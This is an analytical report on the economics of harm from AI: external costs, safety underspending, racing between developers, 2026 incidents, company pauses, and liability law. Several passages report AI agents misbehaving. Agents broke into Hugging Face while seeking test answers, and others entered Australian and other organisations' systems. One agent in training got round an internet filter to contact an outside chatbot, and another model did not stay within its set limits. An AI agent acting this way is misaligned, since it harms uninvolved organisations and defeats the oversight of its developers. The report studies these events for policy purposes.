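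Customers can also use a model to harm other people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its use for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent. It found many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or serious these harms are. Only the additional harm counts as a cost of the model. If a fraudster who would have stolen $1,000 by writing his own emails steals $1,500 with AI, the model's external cost is $500. The fraudster is to blame for the whole theft, but the developer may be able to prevent the extra $500 cheaply by having the model refuse such requests.

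An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking many steps on its own. Some of those steps may accidentally harm people whom nobody meant to involve, even when no one is using the agent to commit a crime. This can happen while a developer is still testing a model, before it has any customers.

Other harms damage systems that everyone shares, such as computer networks, free software and public information. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms which let AI agents work unchecked keep the savings, while hidden errors build up in systems that other people rely on, which they call a "Trojan Horse" externality. They argue from theory and do not measure the size of the problem. Public information can suffer in a similar way. Someone who publishes a thousand convincing false articles misleads some readers and hurts honest writers, whom people now have less reason to trust.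 Each victim may lose too little to make a complaint worthwhile.

A developer can also harm outsiders by making its rivals hurry. Suppose one of five developers releases a model early and the other four shorten their safety tests to catch up. If this raises each rival's chance of a serious accident from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the public faces about 2 percentage points more risk, even though the early developer's own model is as safe as before. Its rivals' lost profits are only a pecuniary loss, like that of Pigou's canal owners, but the extra accident risk is a real external cost. The early developer would not pay for that risk even if every company paid in full for its own accidents.

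### Jobs, electricity and pandemics

Job loss is a hard case for the definition. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and could earn $70 in the same time doing other work. A model now does the translation for $10, which is also what it costs to run. The customer gains $90 and the translator loses $30, so together they are $60 better off. The translator's loss is real, but it is a pecuniary externality because it came through a change in price. A tax to prevent it would keep people doing work that a machine can do more cheaply.

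The example assumes that she finds the other work at once. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers got into trouble, and found lasting losses that averaged about a quarter of their earnings. Hardly anyone can buy insurance against losing a career. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) showed that when insurance markets like this one are missing, effects that pass through prices (pecuniary externalities) can make the whole economy less efficient, so economists cannot always dismiss them.

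Fairness also matters, since the translator gets none of the $60. A government can allow the technology and spend part of the gain on unemployment insurance, retraining or wage support. Some effects of job loss are not pecuniary. When the translator stops earning, the government loses her taxes and may have to pay her benefits. Catalini and colleagues add that when firms automate entry-level work, they stop training the people who would later have been expert enough to check what AI produces. Workers also have some power over employers and governments because they can withhold their labour, and they would lose that power if nobody needed their labour. Most of these are good reasons for insurance, taxes and support for training, but much weaker reasons to let an overseer block a model.

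Higher electricity bills are easier to deal with. A data centre may require new power lines, and if the utility spreads their cost over all its customers, households pay for lines built for the data centre. The added demand can also raise the market price of power. This second effect is a pecuniary externality, because the owners of power stations gain what households lose. A company can compensate households for both, since the utility knows who they are and can estimate the increase. If 100,000 households each paid $5 a month more, the total would be $6 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of a large data centre. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to cover the price increases that its data centres cause. The pledge is voluntary, and someone still has to check the estimates.

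A company can settle an electricity bill after the event, but the only useful time to act against a pandemic started with a model's help is beforehand. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay a sixteenth of that, and no payment would bring back the dead. It would also be hard to prove who was responsible. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and here investigators would also have to find the culprit, show that he needed AI, and work out which of several models he had used. If he had run an open-weight model on his own computer, its developer would have no record of what he asked.

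### The incidents of 2026

AI agents harmed several outside organisations in 2026, though on a small scale. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in July. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

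The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models. Its staff still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens. If 100,000 users had each spent ten minutes on this (the figures are invented), they would have lost about 16,700 hours of work, and few would have sought compensation from OpenAI.

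Other companies' precautions also hindered Hugging Face. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them. The staff used an open-weight model instead.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for security research, but he did not ask for damages (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). The computing power would have gone to developers and researchers in general, so it was not really compensation. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request, although it was helping Hugging Face improve its defences.

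A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI said the suit had no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). California's attorney general also sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These claims remain unproven, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack. California is seeking civil penalties and an order to remedy the danger to the public, but neither would repay Hugging Face for its work.

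The Australian government waited much longer to learn that it was a victim. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no sensitive data, and Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports the prime minister's statement that there was no evidence of access to personal information. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, when it emailed an address that staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but the matter did not come up. These details come from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian account of reporting by Guardian Australia. An OpenAI executive later admitted to an Australian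 parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much earlier.

OpenAI had broad discretion over when to tell anyone about the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, says that disclosing such incidents was still entirely up to the companies, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report them. The Australian government carried out its own review, and taxpayers will pay for it unless OpenAI reimburses the government.

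Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because it searched about 141,000 records of its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had entered the working systems of real organisations. That is about one case in 35,000 records. Even such a low rate produces victims when a company runs so many tests, and the true rate may be higher if the search missed some cases.

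None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to find out how capable they were. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment. If they are right, the problem may be easier to fix, but Hugging Face's clean-up costs were the same. A United Nations scientific panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can control more capable systems. That is true, but the incident also doesn't show that people would lose control of them. A handful of small break-ins is too little evidence to estimate the probability of a disaster thousands of times larger.

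Much of the public evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised traffic engineers had noticed in May.

### Who experts think is exposed

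The incidents show who was harmed in a few cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries on who is exposed to AI risks in general and who is responsible for dealing with them. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

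For nearly every risk, experts typically rated the vulnerability of AI users and the affected public at 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models usually got 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2. The ratings for responsibility were almost the reverse, with developers and public authorities usually getting 4 or 5 and the affected public getting 2 or 3. The experts also gave competition between developers one of the highest severity ratings, which fits the argument that each developer imposes a risk on everyone by making its rivals hurry.

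This supports the premise about outsiders, but less strongly than it first appears. Many AI users are paying customers, who can bargain or leave. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the same division is normal in other industries. Airline passengers are exposed to crashes, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. They see aviation as different because binding standards, enforcement and liability connect the two groups, whereas these hardly exist yet for AI. The ratings of responsibility also combine who could act, who should act and who contributes to the harm, so they can't be used to decide who should pay.

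The study's estimates of catastrophe should be read with more caution. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. They put the chance for dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent, falling to 12 percent with practical precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean $100 billion in losses, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Forecasters in tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

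Specialists in a danger also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its risks. Almost four-fifths of the experts were from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis. The experts largely agreed on who is most exposed but disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so their ratings of exposure deserve more confidence than their probabilities.

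### External benefits

AI also helps many people. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026, and they mention useful work in healthcare, science and education. Developers will probably collect only a small part of what these benefits are worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared profits and productivity in American business from 1948 to 2001. He reasoned that profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept the gains from innovation, but that prices would fall instead if competition passed the gains on. He estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. At that rate, a developer that made $10 billion from an innovation would leave about $445 billion for everyone else.

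Only part of that would be an external benefit. Most of the gains in Nordhaus's study reached customers as lower prices, and a customer who pays $20 for something worth $50 to him is a party to the deal. The clearest external benefits go to people who buy nothing, such as a company that copies a rival's idea, or a patient who recovers because a discovery made with AI led other scientists to a cure. Nordhaus's figure is an average for all kinds of innovation before modern AI, and productivity statistics do not subtract harms such as pollution. Still, the figure suggests that a developer deciding whether to release a model has little financial reason to consider most of the good the model would do, just as the developer has little reason to consider the harm to strangers.

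Harm to outsiders can be worth preventing even when the benefits to them are larger. Suppose a release brings outsiders $20 billion in benefits and $5 billion in harm, and safeguards costing $1 billion would prevent $4 billion of that harm. Someone who looked only at the net benefit would approve the release without the safeguards and miss a further gain of $3 billion. If the benefits and the harm are separable, it is better to deal with each on its own, for example by subsidising medical research and charging for damage.

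The benefits and harms may also go to different people. Someone who loses his savings to a fraudster using an AI model is not helped when the same model improves a stranger's cancer treatment. Economists often approve of a change if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, a test that goes back to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The test does not require the winners to pay that compensation, so the losers still have reason to object.

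External benefits should count when a policy cannot prevent the harm without also losing the benefit. A rule that delays a model by six months may also delay cures, and patients who die waiting are outsiders too. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the lost benefits count for less because patients would wait only a little longer, but the delay would also prevent less harm. The objection about fairness is also weaker when roughly the same people share the risks and the benefits, as they do with roads. Everyone might benefit from new medicines and would be at risk from an engineered pandemic. But voters can change the rules of the road, and they have no vote in the company that accepts the risk on their behalf when it releases a model.

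## Why companies are said to spend too little on preventing harm

After an accident, a developer can lose customers and staff and face lawsuits. The argument's third premise is that these consequences do not deter developers enough, and its fourth is that a company with much to gain judges the risk badly. Economic theory supports both premises under certain assumptions, but the evidence from the companies' conduct in 2026 is more mixed.

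### The spending gap

Suppose a company spends s on safety, and the chance of a disaster, p(s), falls as s rises. If a disaster would cost the company L, the company serves its own interests best by minimising s + p(s)L. Society would prefer the s that minimises s + p(s)H, where H is the whole harm, including the company's own loss.

The numbers in this example are invented. If a company spends s billion dollars on prevention, the chance of a disaster is p(s) = 0.02·e^(−0.5s). The chance is 2 percent when the company spends nothing, and each additional billion cuts the remaining chance by about 39 percent. A disaster would cost $1,000 billion in total, of which the company would bear $100 billion.

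| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $2.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| $1.4 billion | 1% | $2.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
| $4.6 billion | 0.2% | $4.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| $9.2 billion | 0.02% | $9.2 billion | $9.4 billion |

The first dollar of safety spending reduces the company's expected loss by one dollar (0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1), and each later dollar by less, so the company spends nothing. That same first dollar reduces society's expected loss by ten dollars. The best amount for society is 2 × ln 10, or about $4.6 billion, the point at which another dollar of spending saves only one dollar. Compared with no spending, that would leave society $13.4 billion better off and the company $2.8 billion worse off.

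The result depends mostly on the ratio of H to L. Whenever the company and society would both spend something, the gap between them is 2 × ln(H/L) billion dollars, whatever the starting risk. Laws that make developers pay for harm are meant to narrow this gap by raising L. If L were $200 billion, the company would spend $1.4 billion. The result also depends on how well the spending works. If each billion removed only 4 percent of the risk, neither the company nor society would want to spend anything, so there would be no gap. Someone who believes that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe should therefore expect little from larger safety budgets, and has more reason to want a power to stop a release.

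L grows as a company becomes more valuable. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public, so its owners could lose far more than $100 billion in a disaster. But the gap between L and H narrows only if L grows faster than H, and H has grown too because the models have become more dangerous.

The formula also treats safety as a pure cost to the company. If half of every safety dollar came back through a more reliable product, the company in the example would spend $1.4 billion, and the best amount for society would be $6 billion. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that more safety work would be "selfishly good" for the laboratories and that all of them are underinvesting. If he is right, part of the shortfall is a business mistake that better management could correct without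 any new law, but the part caused by the externality would remain.

### Honest mistakes about the risk

The formula multiplies the chance of a disaster by the loss, so a company that underestimates the chance tenfold behaves like one that would bear only a tenth of the loss. If the law made the company in the example pay the full $1,000 billion, but its managers put the starting risk at 0.2 percent, perhaps sincerely, they would again spend nothing on prevention.

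Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) showed how easily people make such mistakes. They gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a traffic accident and paid them for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. The students then negotiated a settlement in pairs, as plaintiff and defendant. When they knew their side before reading the file, 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterward. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence, even though they were paid to be accurate. The experiment tested students rather than engineers, but an engineer who tests a model after the company has announced its release date is in a similar position to the students who knew their side before reading the file.

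An outside overseer can make the opposite mistake. An overseer who put the starting risk at 20 percent when it was really 2 percent would demand $9.2 billion of safety spending, which would cost society $2.8 billion more than the best amount. The managers' mistake of too little caution would cost society more, at $13.4 billion, but the example counts only safety budgets and not the cost of delaying a valuable product.

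### Racing against rivals

Competition can reduce safety further. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores somewhere in between, with a lower score the more it hates losing to that rival.

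Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and each team would score 0.5 if the other won safely. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4 and would score almost 0.4 on average. It would score only 0.3 on average if it let the leader win, so it would cut its precautions and win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting it, and the chance of a disaster is 60 percent. Both teams would do better if the leader could take full precautions, but the leader would lose the race if it did.

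The leader could choose a level of 0.8 if its lead were twice as large, or if the teams minded losing only half as much. More teams usually mean a smaller lead and more danger. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about capabilities, including their own. That is a reason to be careful about publishing how far each developer has got, but not about publishing what precautions it takes.

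In this model, a disaster is as bad for the racers as for anyone else, yet they still cut their precautions, so a developer's wish to survive is not enough to make it careful. The model assumes a single race with one large prize. Real developers release many AI systems and share the market, and customers can leave a careless company, so the model fits AI well only if being first brings a lasting advantage.

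Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as a precedent from an ordinary market. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max, even though it had a great deal to lose. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people and costing Boeing billions of dollars.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition among the businesses that use AI can have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market where one provider sells access to a model and several firms build products with it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies then add their own safety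 training before competing for customers.

Accidents cost an agency money through penalties or a damaged reputation, so an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Because it ignores the rivals' losses, it spends more on safety than would be best for the agencies' combined profits. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it collects only the share of the benefit that it can win in bargaining. If the work cost $6 million and was worth $10 million to the agencies, a provider that could collect half of the benefit would not do it, because it would receive only $5 million.

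Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises spending, though a strict one can reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market. The model covers smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. It counts only accidents that cost a firm money, so a third party's loss matters only if it damages a firm's reputation or leads to a penalty. The analysis is therefore most useful for harms that customers notice and punish. Even for those harms, the party that may underspend is the provider, the role frontier developers play.

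### How much a society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society as a whole should spend. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of economic output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 5 percent of GDP. Jones concluded that spending on this scale could be justified if it reduced the risk effectively enough. In most of the cases he modelled, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP even when he gave no weight to future generations.

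In an earlier draft, Jones compared this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His estimates vary widely with the assumptions. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* lists two of them, 5.9 percent of GDP if the spending removes only a fifth of the risk and 29.5 percent if people also value their children's and grandchildren's lives. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school he could not give the exact number.

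Jones's 1 percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. Actual spending is much harder to establish. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, which would put actual spending below about $300 million. This is weak evidence, because the source is a forum post written with AI's help and its dollar figures do not match its percentages. But even $30 billion, a hundred times as much, would be only a tenth of Jones's figure.

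The companies' own statements do not show whether they spend too little on preventing harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's efforts on risk as "a substantial fraction" of its total effort, which is too vague for comparison. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. After OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to that amount.

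Low spending does not prove that profit is to blame, however. Jones's figure covers everyone's spending, including the government's. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) argues from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war. Governments neglect pandemics even though they have no profit motive to do so. Part of the gap may come from a general human tendency to put off preparing for disasters, which an official overseer could share.

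### What companies promise in writing

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding catastrophic risks, measuring them and keeping them acceptably low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

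Anthropic, which had cited the size of AI's externalities to justify its Long-Term Benefit Trust, scored highest, at 34 percent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers had left out commitments that at least one competitor had made.

Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and they left unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Several judged the danger of their models against what competitors had already released, and if every company did this, each careless release would lower the standard for the next.

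Stelling and colleagues worked for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies, and one of them had helped to write the standard they used. They scored companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Vague wording can be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards will work, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise that it can always claim to have kept. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

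Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition closely resembles the race model, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic can reasonably argue that the world may become less safe if a careful company stops while an equally advanced but careless one continues. But a close rival doesn't make Anthropic's AI model any less dangerous to outsiders. The original pledge would have mattered most in a close race, which it no longer covers.

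### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, which a company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would probably not have done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was forced to pause training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

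On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and soon afterwards paused other training and testing of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. Shelving the release was a commercial sacrifice, but OpenAI continued the series, and by December the UK AI Security Institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

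Anthropic disclosed in August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Hot Air reproduces his post in an otherwise hostile article.

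These decisions count against the simplest reading of the spending formula, in which the company does nothing. They are consistent with a more careful reading, in which a public accident raises both the managers' estimate of the risk and the loss they expect from another accident, so the company's best level of spending rises. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had misbehaved, and Anthropic's August measures followed the break-ins it found in its records. The November delay is better evidence of foresight, because Amodei presented it as preparation for a model that did not exist yet.

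In each of these cases, the company also decided for itself when to stop and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. That confidence may have been justified, but OpenAI was making the judgment while the pause was losing it money.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Amodei's September essay is the best-known argument that good intentions inside one company are not enough. He wanted AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce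 the risk.

He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators, but the agreements depend on others. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had made a similar case when they asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow things down alone.

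In an invented example, five developers each create an independent 1 percent chance of a disaster, so the combined chance is about 4.9 percent. If one of them stops, the chance falls to about 3.9 percent. That company bears the whole cost of stopping but shares the benefit with everyone else. If its customers and engineers then move to the other four, the benefit may be smaller.

Whether an agreement could stop companies from racing depends on what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. An agreement then needs penalties, because every company has a reason to cheat. But each company may prefer to slow down as long as the others do, and race only because it fears being left behind. In that case, proof that the others have slowed down may be enough, and evaluators inside each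 company could provide it.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that covers both kinds of race, as well as a harder case in which the leader pauses and the follower uses the time to catch up. According to the article, Amodei's essay treats China as such a follower and relies on restricting its chip supply, whereas in the preprint's model the follower stops only when it comes to fear a catastrophe more. Checking an agreement would also be difficult, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, whereas missiles can be counted by satellite.

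Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release would not prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

American antitrust law is another obstacle, although it does not stop a company from slowing down by itself. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, competitors who agree to slow a product's development may be illegally restricting output, and the existing exemptions give only partial protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust liability may discourage companies even from cooperation that is plainly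 beneficial.

That point drew criticism. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei had committed Anthropic only to letting others watch, and that the company would keep training at the pace set by competition until rivals and governments acted. Anthropic's six-week delay two months later partly answered the criticism. It also showed that the claim about acting alone is too strong if taken literally, since a leading company can stop for some weeks and keep its place. But it probably cannot take the year or two that Amodei thought would make a large difference unless its rivals do too.

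### Motive, reputation and fear of regulation

Many people doubt the companies' sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A company in that position could benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead and also be frightened by what it sees in its own tests. Outsiders cannot observe motives, so it is more useful to look at what a company gives up.

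Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, recounts one of the clearer sacrifices. Anthropic refused to relax limits on military use of its models, which led to a contract dispute with the government and a court fight.

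Amodei puts more weight on reputation than on virtue. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. But Dubach notes that rivals may have adopted similar frameworks because they all faced the same pressure from regulators. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had copied fewer of each other's best commitments than one would expect if the race to the top were very strong. Reputation works best on practices that recruits and customers can see, but much of what makes a model dangerous is visible only inside the company.

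By the middle of 2026, fear of the government had become a serious motive for AI companies to hold back. In June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A company that has seen this has good reason to pause voluntarily before an official orders it to. Such restraint protects the public as well as any other, but it cannot show that companies would restrain themselves if nobody could stop them.

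## Making developers pay: liability, insurance and taxes

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to prevent that harm without an official telling it how. Liability law, compulsory insurance and taxes all rely on this idea. They make risky decisions more expensive but leave those decisions to the company. How well they work depends on how much the company can pay and whether anyone can quantify the risk.

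### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, people who cause harm pay for it only if they were less careful than they should have been. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand assessed this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a $1 million safety test would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident, it saves $5 million on average, and a developer that skips it is negligent. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

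Negligence and strict liability differ most over harm that reasonable care does not prevent. Suppose a developer takes every sensible precaution, but releasing its model would still cause outsiders $3 billion of harm on average. If the developer expects to earn $2 billion, it will release the model under negligence and hold it back under strict liability. But strict liability charges the developer for harm to outsiders without paying it for benefits to them. If the release would also bring outsiders $4 billion in benefits, it would be worth making, yet strict liability would still lead the developer to hold it back.

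Courts rarely do Hand's calculation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that they usually compare what the defendant did with the best practice in its industry, so an industry can limit its liability by keeping its standards low. This is a danger in AI, where several developers already judge their models against what competitors have released. But courts can reject an industry's habits. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, Hand held the tug owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. A judge would find it harder to decide which safety tests a new kind of AI model needs.

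### The judgment-proof problem

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed how this weakens deterrence. A company with $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger one. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages it could not have paid itself.

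In the earlier example of safety spending, a disaster would cost $1,000 billion, and a company that would bear $100 billion of it spent nothing on prevention. If the law made the company bear $300 billion, it would spend 2 × ln 3, or about $2.2 billion. That is less than half of the $4.6 billion that would be best for society, but the first few billion dollars reduce the risk most. The chance of a disaster would fall from 2 percent to about 0.7 percent, and society would get about five-sixths of the possible gain.

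Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability when a company cannot pay damages in full. Suppose a court requires a company to spend $4.6 billion on safety, and a company that does so pays no damages. It would still lose $100 billion of its own in a disaster. The company would meet the standard if a disaster could otherwise cost it more than about $407 billion in total. Under strict liability, it would spend that much on safety only if it bore the whole $1,000 billion loss. The advantage depends on the court choosing the right standard, which is difficult while nobody agrees on how to make advanced AI safe.

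### Damages for near disasters

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make companies pay for the risk of disasters too large for them to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that courts should award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the harm, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe.

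Suppose a type of failure causes $100 million of harm 99 times out of 100, and a $1 trillion disaster the other time. The company could pay only $100 billion toward the disaster, leaving $900 billion unpaid. To cover that amount on average, it would have to pay about $9.1 billion extra after each smaller accident. It would then have a reason to prevent the failure before the disaster happened.

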